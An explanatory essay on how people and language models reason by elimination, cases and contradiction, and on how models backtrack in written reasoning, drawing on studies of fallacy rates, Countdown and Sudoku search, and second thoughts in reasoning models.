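Crossing 3 × 8 off the list after it fails is an example of elimination, which means rejecting options until one is left. Two other methods are closely related. Reasoning by cases means dividing a situation into possibilities that together cover everything and showing that the same conclusion holds in each. Proof by contradiction means supposing the opposite of a claim and deriving something impossible from it.

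A full solution of the 3, 3, 8, 8 puzzle uses all three. The argument that 3 × 8 cannot be the first step is a proof by contradiction with three cases, one for each pair of numbers that the second step could combine. It rules out one of the twelve possible results of the first step, and similar arguments rule out ten more, leaving only 8/3.

All of this depends on knowing which possibilities have not yet been refuted. Elimination singles out 8/3 only because the list of first steps is complete and the puzzle has a solution. With four 1s there is no solution, so every first step fails, including the last one on the list. An argument by cases fails if it omits a case, even if every line is true. In a proof by contradiction, one must also remember which lines depend on the supposition, because they can't be relied on once it is refuted.

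Sometimes a possibility that was ruled out has to be reconsidered. A player who rules out fractions at the start, as people normally do in this game, will find that every other first step fails and that the only option left is to allow fractions again.

### Is Jane watching television?

Here is a problem in which most of the difficulty lies in keeping the list:

- Either Jane is kneeling by the fire and watching television, or Mark is at the window and looking into the garden.
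- Jane is kneeling by the fire.

Is Jane watching television? It is tempting to say yes, but this doesn't follow. The "either ... or" sentence is true as long as one of its halves is true. If Mark is at the window and looking into the garden, the sentence is true whatever Jane is doing, so she could be kneeling by the fire with the television off. These are the possibilities once we know that Jane is kneeling:

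| Jane is watching television | Mark is at the window and looking into the garden | Do the premises allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | yes |
| no | no | no |

Someone who answers "yes" has left out the third row. That Jane is kneeling fits the first half of the sentence so well that it seems to settle which half is true, but it gives no information about Mark, so it can't rule out the half about him.

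### Alternatives as answers to a question

In 2013, Philipp Koralus and Salvador Mascarenhas proposed an explanation of such mistakes called the erotetic theory of reasoning ("erotetic" means "about questions"). According to the theory, people treat the first premise as a question about whether we are in the situation with Jane or the one with Mark. They then treat the second premise as the strongest possible answer and discard every alternative that fits it less well.

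The theory is precise enough to run as a program. Write $K$ for "Jane is kneeling", $T$ for "Jane is watching television", and $W$ and $G$ for the two statements about Mark. The first premise gives two alternatives, $\{K,T\}$ and $\{W,G\}$. When new information $\delta$ arrives, each alternative $\gamma$ gets a score, and only the highest scorers stay:

$$\text{score}(\gamma)=|\gamma\cap\delta|$$

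This counts the statements the alternative shares with the new information. With $\delta=\{K\}$, the alternative about Jane scores 1 and the one about Mark scores 0. Only the one about Jane, $\{K,T\}$, remains, and it contains $T$, so the answer is "yes".

One can correct the error by first asking, for each alternative, whether Jane is kneeling. This splits the alternative about Mark in two, which gives $\{K,T\}$, $\{W,G,K\}$ and $\{W,G,\text{not }K\}$. Given that Jane is kneeling, these now score 1, 1 and 0. The first two survive, but only one of them contains $T$, so the answer is correctly "not necessarily".

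The same procedure often gives the right answer straight away. *Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, 2023) uses the example "If there is an ace in the hand, there is a king" followed by "There is an ace". The first premise allows two alternatives, a hand with an ace and a king or a hand with no ace. The second premise rules out the hand with no ace, so there is a king, and no further question changes that. Koralus has proved that conclusions are sound when they would survive any further question, but asking every question usually takes too much work.

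Koralus and Wang-Maścianica report that in several studies of a card problem with the same form as the one about Jane, most participants drew the invalid conclusion that the theory predicts. Experiments also support the theory's prediction that fewer people will make the mistake if they hear the premises in reverse order, because it is hard to take a sentence as the answer to a question that hasn't come up yet.

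### The same problems for 38 models

In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used the theory to test language models. Their program generated problems by randomly altering and combining four simple patterns, including the one in the Jane problem. It kept a problem only if the theory predicted a definite conclusion that doesn't follow from the premises. Of the 400 problems it produced, 17 turned out not to meet the conditions, which left 383.

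Richardson and colleagues set the problems in twelve mostly fanciful worlds, such as an alchemist's laboratory where cosmic dust may be "transmuting", so that models could not rely on familiar facts. They asked 38 models what, if anything, followed, and mentioned that the answer might be nothing. A smaller model translated each reply into logical notation without seeing the premises, and a logic program checked whether the conclusion followed. Their measure of human-like error is

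$$\text{fallacy rate}=\frac{\text{wrong answers that the theory predicts}}{\text{all wrong answers}}$$

If a model gives 200 wrong answers and 50 of them match the theory's prediction, its fallacy rate is 25 per cent. Because the rate is a share of wrong answers only, a model that makes few mistakes can still have a high rate.

When stronger models were wrong, they tended more often to be wrong in the way people are. Strength was measured by ratings on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two models gave the better reply. The correlation between a model's rating and the share of its errors that were predicted fallacies was modest (0.36), accounting for only about 13 per cent of the variation between models. Accuracy averaged 41 per cent and had no relation to the ratings. The share of all answers that were predicted fallacies did not rise significantly with the ratings, so the results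 do not show that stronger models fall for more fallacies overall.

One of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's mistakes involved only two premises. The first was that moon 2 either is or isn't visible to the naked eye, and the second was that either asteroid B or moon 2 is visible. The first premise rules nothing out, yet the model concluded that moon 2 is visible, missing the possibility that only the asteroid is.

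Reversing the premises helped models too, correcting 20 to 88 per cent of their fallacies, depending on the model. The effect was statistically significant for 27 of the 38 models. Some answers would probably have changed on a second run anyway, so part of the improvement may be chance.

The study is a weak test of careful reasoning by cases, because the prompts that Richardson and colleagues print tell the model to answer immediately, and reasoning models had only 2,400 tokens for thinking. Still, o1-mini, an early reasoning model, seems to have made very few of the predicted fallacies. Reversal removed half of them, but the test statistic is so small that the drop could have been from two to one. The same calculation gives about 65 fallacies for GPT-4o and nearly 90 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A low count doesn't prove good logic, since Mistral 7B, the lowest-rated model, comes out at about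 six and presumably made other mistakes instead.

### Is the mistake peculiar to next-token prediction?

People drop possibilities too early, so the mistake can't be a sign that a system merely predicts tokens. The program that implements the erotetic theory is an even clearer counterexample. It has no training data or word probabilities, but it drops the alternative about Mark because its rule keeps only the best match, as any system with such a rule will.

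Language models may still have acquired the habit through next-token prediction. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica gave three OpenAI models 61 problems from a book on the theory. GPT-3 produced the predicted fallacy on 18 per cent of them, GPT-3.5 on 33 per cent and GPT-4 on 34 per cent. They argue that good and bad inferences come from the same procedure, so a model that learns the procedure from text will also learn the fallacies, even if nearly all the text is correct. Richardson and colleagues claim no cause, but they mention two other possibilities. Stronger models may have seen more fallacious human reasoning in training, or later training on human feedback may make models reason alike.

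A critic could accept the learning story as support for premise 2, the claim that likely text depends on which words go together. "Kneeling by the fire" and "watching television" appear side by side in the problem, so simple association would also produce "yes". Changing the second half of the sentence to "or Jane is not kneeling by the fire" makes "yes" correct, but it doesn't separate the two explanations, because word association and the erotetic procedure both predict "yes" in either version. A model that answers "yes" only to the changed version has followed the logic. If a model answers "yes" to both, researchers would have to look in its hidden states for the alternative about Mark. That alternative may well be there, since Ding's experiments with garden-path sentences found that models retain readings the text has already ruled out. The fault could therefore lie in how a model uses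 its alternatives rather than in whether it stores them.

Either way, a model can avoid the error while writing one token at a time. It can write "Case 1: the half about Jane is true" and "Case 2: the half about Mark is true", work through both, and read the list back from its own text. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica report preliminary evidence that models make fewer such mistakes when prompts based on the theory get them to consider further questions.

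### Choosing the wrong answer on purpose

Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023) tested elimination directly in *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*. They gave models questions with two possible answers and asked for the correct answer in some runs and the incorrect one in others. With two options these are the same task, since rejecting one means accepting the other.

GPT-3.5 and models from the LLaMA-2 and Falcon families always did worse when they had to name the incorrect answer than when they had to name the correct one. The smaller models often did worse than chance at naming the incorrect answer, although the gap between the two tasks narrowed as models grew. On school science questions, with reasoning written out, GPT-3.5 agreed with itself 97 per cent of the time when asked twice for the correct answer, but its picks and its eliminations agreed only 85.5 per cent of the time. Random variation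 therefore does not explain the disagreement between the two tasks. Some explanations argued that an option was correct when the task was to say why it was wrong.

Balepur and colleagues suspect that models struggle because training text explains why right answers are right far more often than why wrong ones are wrong. This resembles premise 3, that finished texts leave out the rejected attempts. They didn't test this explanation, and the unusual instruction may also have made the task harder. Still, such errors add up in longer eliminations. If the option a model rejects is wrong 90 per cent of the time, the right answer survives three independent rounds only 73 per cent of the time.

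These models are now several generations old. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) repeats the comparison with 31 newer ones, using questions with more than two options. A model receives credit for the share of wrong options it eliminates, and nothing if it eliminates the right answer. These are some results on 1,000 school science questions:

| Model | Picking the right answer, % correct | Elimination score, % |
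|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.4 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-80B Instruct | 96.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen3-80B Thinking | 96.5 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 96.4 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 96.7 | 96.1 |
| GPT-5 | 98.0 | 97.3 |

The Qwen pairs are the most informative. In each pair, the "Thinking" model writes out its reasoning before it answers, while the "Instruct" model doesn't have to. The two are almost equally good at picking the right answer, but the Thinking model is clearly better at elimination. Both write one token at a time, so writing this way can't explain why the Instruct models are worse at elimination. Reasoning models also less often pick an answer in one run that they eliminate in another.

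The two columns measure slightly different things. A model loses points in the second one for not ruling out wrong options, so a low score can reflect caution. *Check The Scoreboard* attributes Llama 3.1 70B's elimination score of 14.2 per cent to reluctance to rule options out. But the same model scored zero when it had to give a probability for each option, so it may instead have had trouble with the required format.

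Elimination also appears in what reasoning models write. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) gave twelve models the answer options without the question, and GPT-5 still chose correctly on 55.7 per cent of the science items. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes discarded options that were false in themselves. For example, one model rejected a food chain because spiders eat insects rather than grass. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer, though these texts passed several checks for consistency. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to find explanations, counts an option as eliminated only if the model gives a reason for rejecting it, such as a conflict with the facts, so merely listing the alternatives does not qualify.

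All these tests give the model a list of possibilities, which makes them easier than the Jane problem in one respect. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared 27 models with and without options and found that large models that could reason after seeing the options did much better than when they had to produce an answer themselves. But a list can also hurt performance. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which tests reasoning about what other people believe, reasoning models improved when the options were removed. With options in view, they often stopped working through the story and looked for superficial reasons to favour one option. High scores on multiple-choice elimination therefore don't show that a model can draw up a complete list of cases on its own.

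### Valid steps that lead nowhere

Choosing between valid steps raises a similar problem, because the steps not taken have to be kept available for later. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, tested this on GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a further-trained version of GPT-3. In one of their examples, Fae is a cat, all cats are carnivores, no carnivore is herbivorous, and all carnivores are mammals. The model has to decide whether the statement "Fae is not herbivorous" is true.

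After "Fae is a carnivore", two steps are valid. "Fae is not herbivorous" finishes the proof, while "Fae is a mammal" leads away from the goal, to vertebrates and animals. Most test problems used invented categories such as "wumpus", so that the model had to rely on the stated rules. Because the sentences had a simple form, Saparov and He could translate each line the model wrote into logic and check it.

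In the longest problems with invented categories, 93 per cent of the best model's steps were valid. When a proof failed, the first departure from the correct path was usually a valid but unhelpful step. Saparov and He use the word "greedy" in their title because the model took an available step without making sure that it led to the goal. In their main experiments, they had the model write its most likely token each time, so random sampling did not cause these wrong turns.

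An unhelpful step does less damage here than in the game of 24, where 3 × 8 uses up two numbers. After the model writes "Fae is a mammal", "Fae is a carnivore" is still true and still in the text, so the model only has to go back to it. It sometimes did, but it was less likely to return the longer it had been off the correct path. Example proofs that showed a search recovering from wrong turns didn't eliminate the problem.

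Every proof in this experiment applied one kind of rule, which leads from "all cats are carnivores" and "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a carnivore". Saparov and He left open whether models could handle other forms of deduction. A mathematical result from late 2026 answers this for proof by contradiction. In Lean, "this number is not zero" means that supposing it is zero leads to a contradiction, so the checked proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8 is formally a proof by contradiction. It is far beyond anything GPT-3 could write, although the finished proof doesn't show how many other suppositions the model tried and abandoned.

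## Backtracking when earlier words cannot be changed

When a model playing the game of 24 gives up on 3 × 8, it has to make the 3 and the 8 available again. It can't erase the failed attempt, so it has to write that the attempt failed, name the choice it is returning to, and continue from there.

### A search written out line by line

Here is a short search of this kind on the numbers 3, 3, 8, 8. The last column lists what the model has to take from the earlier text to get each line right.

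| | Line the model writes | What it has to read back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Try 3 × 8 = 24. Left: 3, 8, 24. | The four numbers in the question |
| 2 | 8 − 3 = 5. Left: 5, 24. | The numbers left in line 1 |
| 3 | 5 and 24 don't make 24. Back to 3, 8, 24. | The target, and the numbers left in line 1 |
| 4 | 8 ÷ 3 = 8/3. Left: 8/3, 24. | The numbers in line 3, and the fact that line 2 tried 8 − 3 |
| 5 | 8/3 and 24 don't make 24. Give up 3 × 8. Back to 3, 3, 8, 8. | The target, and the four numbers in the question |
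| 6 | Try 8 ÷ 3 = 8/3. Left: 3, 8, 8/3. | The numbers in line 5, and the fact that line 1 tried 3 × 8 |
| 7 | 3 − 8/3 = 1/3. Left: 8, 1/3. | The numbers left in line 6 |
| 8 | 8 ÷ 1/3 = 24. | The numbers left in line 7, and the target |

The earlier lines stay the same throughout this search. After line 5, the model has four numbers available again because it has copied an earlier state to the end of the text, where the next line can start from it.

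The model can go wrong in several ways. In line 7 it has to use "Left: 3, 8, 8/3" and ignore the very similar "Left: 3, 8, 24" in line 1. In line 6 it has to notice that it has already tried 3 × 8, or it will keep repeating that step. And in line 5 it gives up on 3 × 8 after trying only two of the eighteen possible second steps. That guess is correct here, but a model that gives up on the right first step will miss the solution.

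*Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) prints a longer search for a Countdown problem, making 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. Near the beginning, the text records that 74 − 44 and 36 − 24 would leave 30 and 12. It then records 24 other two-step results before it returns to 30 and 12 and finds that 30 − 12 = 18. Every entry has a label, and every return restates the target, the numbers left and the operations so far. The second half of premise 4, that unchosen options leave no trace, is false of a text like this because the text includes those options.

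Restating the state also means that the model doesn't have to reread the whole search. *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws* (Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues, 2026) shows that short notes can replace rereading the full text, though on a task without backtracking. The model has to write the colours at the tips of a large branching tree in which no branch may have the same colour as the one it grows from. If it sees only the recent part of its own text, it usually writes a sequence that no such tree could have. If it also keeps notes, it can write correct sequences, and the notes need to grow only with the logarithm of the sequence's length.

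### The objection that this only imitates search

In *Step Back to Leap Forward* (AAAI 2026), Yang, Zhu and colleagues argue that written searches are a superficial imitation of real search. A search program can change its state, but a language model has to treat its earlier tokens as "fixed historical context rather than modifiable state representations", which they say rules out genuine backtracking. They also blame this constraint for the loops, false transitions between states and great length often found in written searches.

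This is unconvincing as a claim about what backtracking is. An accountant corrects a wrong ledger entry without erasing it, by adding a second entry that restores the right balance. Backtracking requires only that the next step depend on the restored state. A model does this if it writes line 7 from the numbers in line 6 and not from those in line 1.

Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, prove that a transformer can do this. They use 3-SAT, the problem of meeting every condition in a list. Here is a small example with three statements, x, y and z. Each condition requires at least one of its options to hold:

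1. x is false, y is false, or z is true
2. x is false, y is false, or z is false
3. x is false, y is true, or z is true

The standard method is to guess, deduce what follows, and go back to the last guess when a condition becomes impossible to meet:

- Guess that x is true, then that y is true.
- Condition 1 has one option left, so z must be true.
- Condition 2 now has no options left, so this attempt has failed.
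- Go back to the second guess. Keep x true and make y false.
- Condition 3 has one option left, so z must be true.
- Every condition is met.

Pan and colleagues specify the weights of a transformer that writes out this procedure token by token. When it reaches a dead end, it writes a marker that means "backtrack", followed by the choices it is keeping. To find its current state, it looks for the last marker and reads only the choices after it. The failed attempt stays in the text before the marker, but the network does not attend to it. The history is fixed, as Yang and colleagues say, but the state still changes because the network recomputes it from the choices after the last marker.

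The deductions come from simple counting. For condition $i$, the network computes

$$n_i=\sum_{l} c_{i,l}\,a_l$$

Here $l$ runs over all options, such as "x is true" and "x is false". The number $c_{i,l}$ is 1 if condition $i$ includes option $l$, and $a_l$ is 1 if the current choices have not ruled that option out. Both are 0 otherwise, so $n_i$ is the number of options that condition $i$ has left. The attempt has failed if $n_i$ is 0, and the remaining option must hold if $n_i$ is 1. Attention can compute this count for all conditions at once, so a longer list of conditions doesn't require a longer chain of thought.

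The network needs only seven layers. Pan and colleagues built a working version for problems with up to 20 statements, and it answered all 102,000 random test problems correctly. A third of the test sets consisted of pairs of problems that differ by a single token, only one of which has a solution. This is a strict form of the test that changes the logic while keeping the wording nearly the same, and a system that relied on surface features would fail it.

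### What the proof leaves open

The theorem uses a different network for each problem size, because small inaccuracies in attention stop a fixed set of weights from working on ever larger problems. For $p$ statements, the proof allows chains of up to $p\cdot 2^{p+1}$ tokens, or about 42 million for 20 statements. On the random test problems, the longest chains for 20 statements stayed below about 500 tokens, because deduction removes most of the guesses.

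Pan and colleagues set the weights themselves, so the proof doesn't show that training would find them. They also trained ordinary transformers with 70 and 160 million parameters on written searches. On new problems of the sizes seen in training, these networks correctly judged whether a solution existed at least 99 per cent of the time. Every step of the search was valid in 86 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on how the problems were made. Accuracy fell sharply on problems with more statements than in training, so the backtracking method the networks had learned didn't work at every size.

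This refutes the claim that a system which can only add words can't backtrack. The complaint about length is stronger, and Yang and colleagues' maze experiments support it. They compared two ways of training the same small model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. One version, based on an earlier system called Searchformer, writes out its whole search and deletes nothing. In the other, a program removes failed steps and the model tries again from the step before.

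| | 20 × 20 mazes, % correct | Tokens | 30 × 30 mazes, % correct | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole search stays in the text | 95.2 | 3,677 | 88.1 | 7,953 |
| Program removes failed steps | 94.2 | 317 | 88.2 | 395 |

On this task, the two versions are about equally accurate, but the one that can't delete anything, and so keeps its failed attempts in the text, needs 12 to 20 times as many tokens.

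### When small errors add up

Long texts also give a model more chances to make mistakes. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, LeCun's formula, $(1-e)^n$, gives only a 13 per cent chance that 200 tokens are all correct. Bachmann and Nagarajan, who use the same figures, add that if a model has learned to predict each token well, a separate procedure that checks for errors and backtracks might still get a correct answer from it.

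If the model corrects nine in ten of its errors, only one token in 1,000 leaves a lasting error, and the chance of a correct answer rises to 82 per cent.

| Errors caught and repaired | Lasting errors per 1,000 tokens | Chance that 200 tokens are correct | Chance that 2,000 tokens are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 13% | almost zero |
| 6 in 10 | 4 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 9 in 10 | 1 | 82% | 14% |
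| 99 in 100 | 0.1 | 98% | 82% |

A model that repairs nine errors in ten can write ten times as much before its chance of success falls to the same level, but that chance still shrinks as the text gets longer. R1-Zero, whose answers grew to thousands of tokens, averaged 77.9 per cent on the AIME. For an answer of 5,000 tokens, the formula gives that result only if the model leaves about one unrepaired error per 20,000 tokens. The model either rarely made errors that mattered or repaired nearly all of them.

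These figures depend on several assumptions:

- All tokens are equally likely to be wrong, and one error doesn't make another more or less likely. If one answer in ten contains 20 errors and the rest contain none, the average error rate over 200 tokens is still 1 per cent, but 90 per cent of the answers are correct.
- All errors are equally easy to catch, and missing one doesn't make it more likely that the model misses the next. In practice, a model that has misread a question may misread it again when it checks.
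- Repairs always work, and checking does no harm. But the extra words can contain errors of their own, and a model may "correct" a step that was right.
- Only one text counts as correct. A model that writes 8 × 3 instead of 3 × 8 has made an error by this standard, though the difference is harmless.

*Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence on how often a model's hidden states reveal its own errors. Ye and colleagues trained networks on word problems in which some quantities depend on others. The typical mistake was to start calculating a quantity before the ones it depends on were known. A simple readout of the hidden states, trained to tell whether a quantity could be calculated yet, was right 99 per cent of the time overall, but when the network had just made a mistake, it detected the mistake only about 60 per cent of the time. Errors that a model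 actually makes are harder to detect than errors in general, so a detector's average accuracy is too optimistic to use in the formula.

### Training on failed attempts

These networks had seen only correct solutions. According to premise 3, most training text also leaves out failed attempts. If this is why models backtrack badly, adding them to the training data should help.

Gandhi and colleagues tested this on Countdown with four numbers and targets from 10 to 100. They trained two versions of a 250-million-parameter network from scratch, with the same number of training steps. One version learned from the shortest correct solutions to 500,000 problems. The other learned from written searches on the same problems, including dead ends. Simple search programs produced these searches using 12 different strategies, and only 57 per cent reached the target.

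The network trained on correct solutions solved 25.7 per cent of new problems, and the one trained on searches solved 51.3 per cent, although its training data contained far fewer correct solutions. The network trained on searches did not closely copy any one of the 12 strategies. It made about two arithmetic errors per search on average, so it must often have reached the target despite them. Further training on its own successful searches raised its success rate by about five percentage points. After further training, the models also solved about 4 per cent of a set of hard problems that all 12 strategies had failed to solve.

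Ye and colleagues made a similar change to their word problems. A program inserted mistakes into correct solutions, each followed by a marker that means "go back" and then by the right step. For example, a calculation of the number of backpacks in a school might stop partway, followed by the marker and a calculation of the number of classrooms, which is needed first. With mistakes inserted at about half the steps, accuracy rose from 78 to 94 per cent on one set of problems that needed 23 operations, more than the maximum of 15 in training. The total amount of training text stayed the same, so the network had seen fewer problems.

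The network learned from the training text what to do after a mistake, but it did not often make mistakes itself. When the program inserted mistakes at 20 per cent of the steps in that text, the network went back less than 0.3 times per problem on average. A correct step was still the most likely one at every point in the training text, and the network usually wrote the most likely step.

Ye and colleagues also tested deletion, using a network trained only on correct solutions. Whenever the readout of its hidden states indicated a mistake, a program deleted the sentence and had the network write another. Accuracy rose from 78 to 80 per cent, a much smaller gain than from training on inserted mistakes. One likely reason is that after a deletion the network has exactly the same text to work from as before, so it tends to make the same choice again. If the failed attempt stayed in the text,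 the network could take it into account. The result shows that being able to delete words doesn't make a model good at backtracking, but because the two networks were trained differently, it doesn't show how much of the gap is due to leaving the words in place.

Recognising a mistake was also much easier to learn than correcting it. A network trained on correct solutions needed only small adjustments to recognise mistakes. Similarly light fine-tuning on text with inserted mistakes did not teach the network to correct itself. Ye and colleagues had to retrain all the weights on a large amount of such text to achieve that. They suspect that correction is harder because the network must also revise its internal calculations to find an alternative.

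Developers can produce this kind of text easily. Ye and colleagues got nearly the same benefit from fake mistakes, which they made by copying a later step of a correct solution to an earlier place and marking it as an error. A program can do this without analyzing the solution. Premise 3 may therefore describe the text people write, but it doesn't have to limit what models learn.

### One long search or many short attempts

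In Gandhi and colleagues' comparison, the network that searches has the advantage of doing much more computation per problem, because its searches are far longer than a three-line solution. The other network could use the same computation to write many separate solutions, and a program could pick out one that reaches the target.

Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, compared backtracking with independent attempts at equal computation. They trained small networks from scratch, with 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku. One network for each game was trained on written searches and generated a single text of up to 4,096 tokens per problem. The other was trained only on correct solutions and generated many independent attempts. Independent attempts did better on 200 new Countdown problems at every level of computation, while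 backtracking did better on Sudoku.

Attention is part of the explanation, because the network compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Not counting the question, a text of 4,000 tokens requires about 8 million comparisons in each attention head, while 100 attempts of 40 tokens each require about 80,000 in total. The rest of the network's computation is the same for each token, so total computation differs by a smaller factor, but a long search always takes more computation than the same number of tokens in short attempts.

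The Countdown searches were also not very good. The program that produced them tried options in a fixed order and solved only 57 per cent of the problems. The network learned to search in a similar way and tended to make many mistakes on the same problems as the program. The other network, which had no search order to imitate, needed no more than ten attempts for most of the problems it could solve.

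Qin and colleagues found that training on a mixture of 32 search strategies raised accuracy, though not to the level of independent attempts. Leaving out the last step of each search from the training text brought the network close to that level. Spelling out every step had wasted tokens, because the network could apparently work out the last one without writing it down, just as the search on 3, 3, 8, 8 rejects 5 and 24 in line 3 without listing all six results.

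A Sudoku solution needs more choices than a Countdown solution. A Countdown problem with four numbers takes only three steps, and there are 1,152 ways to play it. In the Sudoku puzzles, about 60 of the 81 cells are empty. Suppose a puzzle requires ten guesses between two digits, and a wrong guess leads to a contradiction immediately. A player who goes back after each wrong guess needs 15 guesses on average. A player who starts again from an empty grid each time and guesses all ten at random needs 1,024 attempts on average. Real contradictions often appear later, and a trained network doesn't guess blindly, but the advantage of keeping correct earlier choices grows quickly with the number of choices.

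Making independent attempts also requires a way to pick out a correct one. In both games a program can check an answer easily, so one correct attempt is enough. For a question about history or medicine, there may be no such check, and a correct attempt could go unrecognized. Qin and colleagues didn't test tasks of that kind.

### Where reasoning models get it from

Nobody trained R1-Zero on written searches before reinforcement learning, yet it learned to write alternative approaches and start over. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already writes occasionally, so the pretrained model must have sometimes produced at least rudimentary forms of backtracking, such as a brief check of a result. Training could then have built longer searches from these.

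Citing two studies from 2025, Yang and colleagues claim that reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning cannot search and backtrack better than the pretrained models they started from. If that is right, reinforcement learning only makes existing behaviour more frequent.

Qin and colleagues' results only partly fit this claim. They trained both of their Countdown networks further with the kind of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used. In a summary of the work, they report that the network that could already backtrack improved to nearly 70 per cent, well above the 57 per cent of the search program it had learned from. They attribute the gain to search strategies that were not in its training text. The network without backtracking reached 42 per cent on its first attempt, but its attempts became more alike, so extra ones helped less than before.

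In this experiment, reinforcement learning improved a search ability that the networks had already learned, and took it beyond the searches in their training text. This is also the most plausible account of R1-Zero, though small networks that play one number game are weak evidence about a large model pretrained on text of every kind. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare how often the large model goes back to an earlier choice and succeeds, before and after reinforcement learning. Counting the word "wait" would not be enough, because a model can write it without changing its approach.

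### Countdown scores in 2026

Yang and colleagues also report more recent results on Countdown. They trained Llama 3.2 on correct solutions and on unfinished ones that end in a wrong step and a "backtrack" marker. As the model works on a problem, a program has it write several continuations and drops any that contain the marker. The program can also take the model back one step from a dropped continuation.

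Trained only on correct solutions, the 1-billion-parameter model solved 28.6 per cent of problems with familiar targets. With the new training and 32 continuations, it solved 70.7 per cent when the program never went back a step and 73.5 per cent when it could go back once. Extra attempts account for some of the gain, but the model had also learned to recognise bad steps, which helped much more than returning to earlier ones. Going back further helped little more, because the model's new continuations became too similar.

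Yang and colleagues compare this with other small models. TinyZero and Mini-R1 are small-scale copies of DeepSeek's approach, trained with reinforcement learning.

| Model | Countdown, % correct | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-R1 | 50.0 | 300 |
| Stream of Search | 55.5 | 3,160 |
| TinyZero | 61.8 | 402 |
| Yang and colleagues, with one step back | 72.8 | 355 |
| The same model after training on its own solutions | 79.6 | 34 |

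The models differ in size and training, so small differences in the table mean little. The last row is the most surprising. Yang and colleagues collected the correct solutions that their system had found by searching, trained the model on them, and repeated this twice. The resulting model writes one short solution with no search in it, and it does better than the version that could backtrack. An answer of 34 tokens has room for three equations and little else, so anything the model does to avoid dead ends now happens in its hidden states. In this game at least, the model could get much of the benefit of written backtracking by learning to choose better steps. The leading models of 2026 are far larger than any of these and could score very differently on such puzzles.

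## Whether written second thoughts change the answer

Reasoning models write many second thoughts, such as "wait, let me check that", unlike the Countdown model that answers in 34 tokens, which writes none. Even if reasoning models learned to write them from their training text, as critics argue, second thoughts can still help them reach the right answer.

Researchers can test whether a second thought is useful by removing or altering it and checking whether the final answer changes. Because models sample their tokens, this means comparing how often each answer occurs over many runs. Suppose a model has failed with 3 × 8 on the 3, 3, 8, 8 puzzle and writes "Wait, I could start with 8 ÷ 3". If it then succeeds 80 times in 100, but only 20 times in 100 when it writes something else at that point, the sentence affects the answer. If it succeeds 80 times in 100 either way, the sentence has no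 effect on its success rate.

There are three kinds of test:

- Cutting: researchers stop the text early and ask for the answer. If the answer is the same as before, the model didn't need the rest.
- Inserting: they put an error or a misleading passage into the text and see whether the model recovers.
- Resampling: as in forking-paths analysis, they let the model write on many times, here to compare the answers with and without a chosen sentence.

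### Where "wait" comes from

Critics are mostly right that models pick up the word "wait" from their training text. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 cases of reinforcement learning on pretrained models that hardly ever wrote the word. Accuracy on a set of competition problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" stayed almost absent in 17 cases. In OLMo-3, a model whose developers released every training stage, the word became about a hundred times as frequent during a late part of pretraining that included written-out reasoning. Reinforcement learning then more than doubled its frequency.

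OLMo-3 writes "wait" partly in response to errors, though also after many correct steps. Kou and colleagues gave the model the opening steps of a solution, either correct or with one arithmetic error added. After reinforcement learning, it wrote "wait" within two sentences in 73.7 per cent of cases with an error and 25.4 per cent of cases without one. Before reinforcement learning, the figures were 47.1 and 19.9 per cent.

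### Stopping at the first answer

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examines what reasoning models write after their first possible answer. It covers 3,427 responses to mathematics problems from each of eight models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Another model was used to find every point at which a response reached an answer. Over 90 per cent of the later passages ended with the same answer as before or another correct one. Usually, under 2 per cent changed a wrong answer to a right one. The later passages made up 17 to 48 per cent of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

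They also ran a cutting test on Qwen3-8B, in which a program ended the reasoning as soon as it detected a first answer:

| Test | Full reasoning, % correct | Stopped at first answer, % correct | Tokens saved, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 | 97.4 | 94.4 | 49.4 |
| AMC | 93.0 | 90.0 | 36.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 82.1 | 77.9 | 28.7 |
| Olympiad Bench | 80.2 | 76.9 | 28.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 70.8 | 65.0 | 23.2 |

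On Math500 the error rate more than doubles, from 2.6 to 5.6 per cent. Some of the increase may come from the program stopping before the model had settled on an answer.

When errors are rare, even a useful check can be expected to produce a low share of corrections. If 100 of 1,000 steps contained an error, OLMo-3's rates imply that the model would write "wait" after about 74 of the wrong steps and 229 of the correct ones, so three-quarters of its second thoughts would have nothing to correct. The check could still be worth having, since the model would reconsider most of the wrong steps.

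Kang and colleagues count a second thought only if it comes after the first answer, which leaves out much of what people mean by backtracking. If a model gives up on 3 × 8 before proposing any solution to the puzzle, they count that change as part of its first try. Their results are therefore little evidence about second thoughts in the middle of a search.

Second thoughts may also help during training. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models, keeping the amount of training text the same, and found that training on responses that gave an answer six times instead of once raised accuracy by about four percentage points. Nearly all of the gain came from better first answers.

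### Answers settled before the reasoning is written

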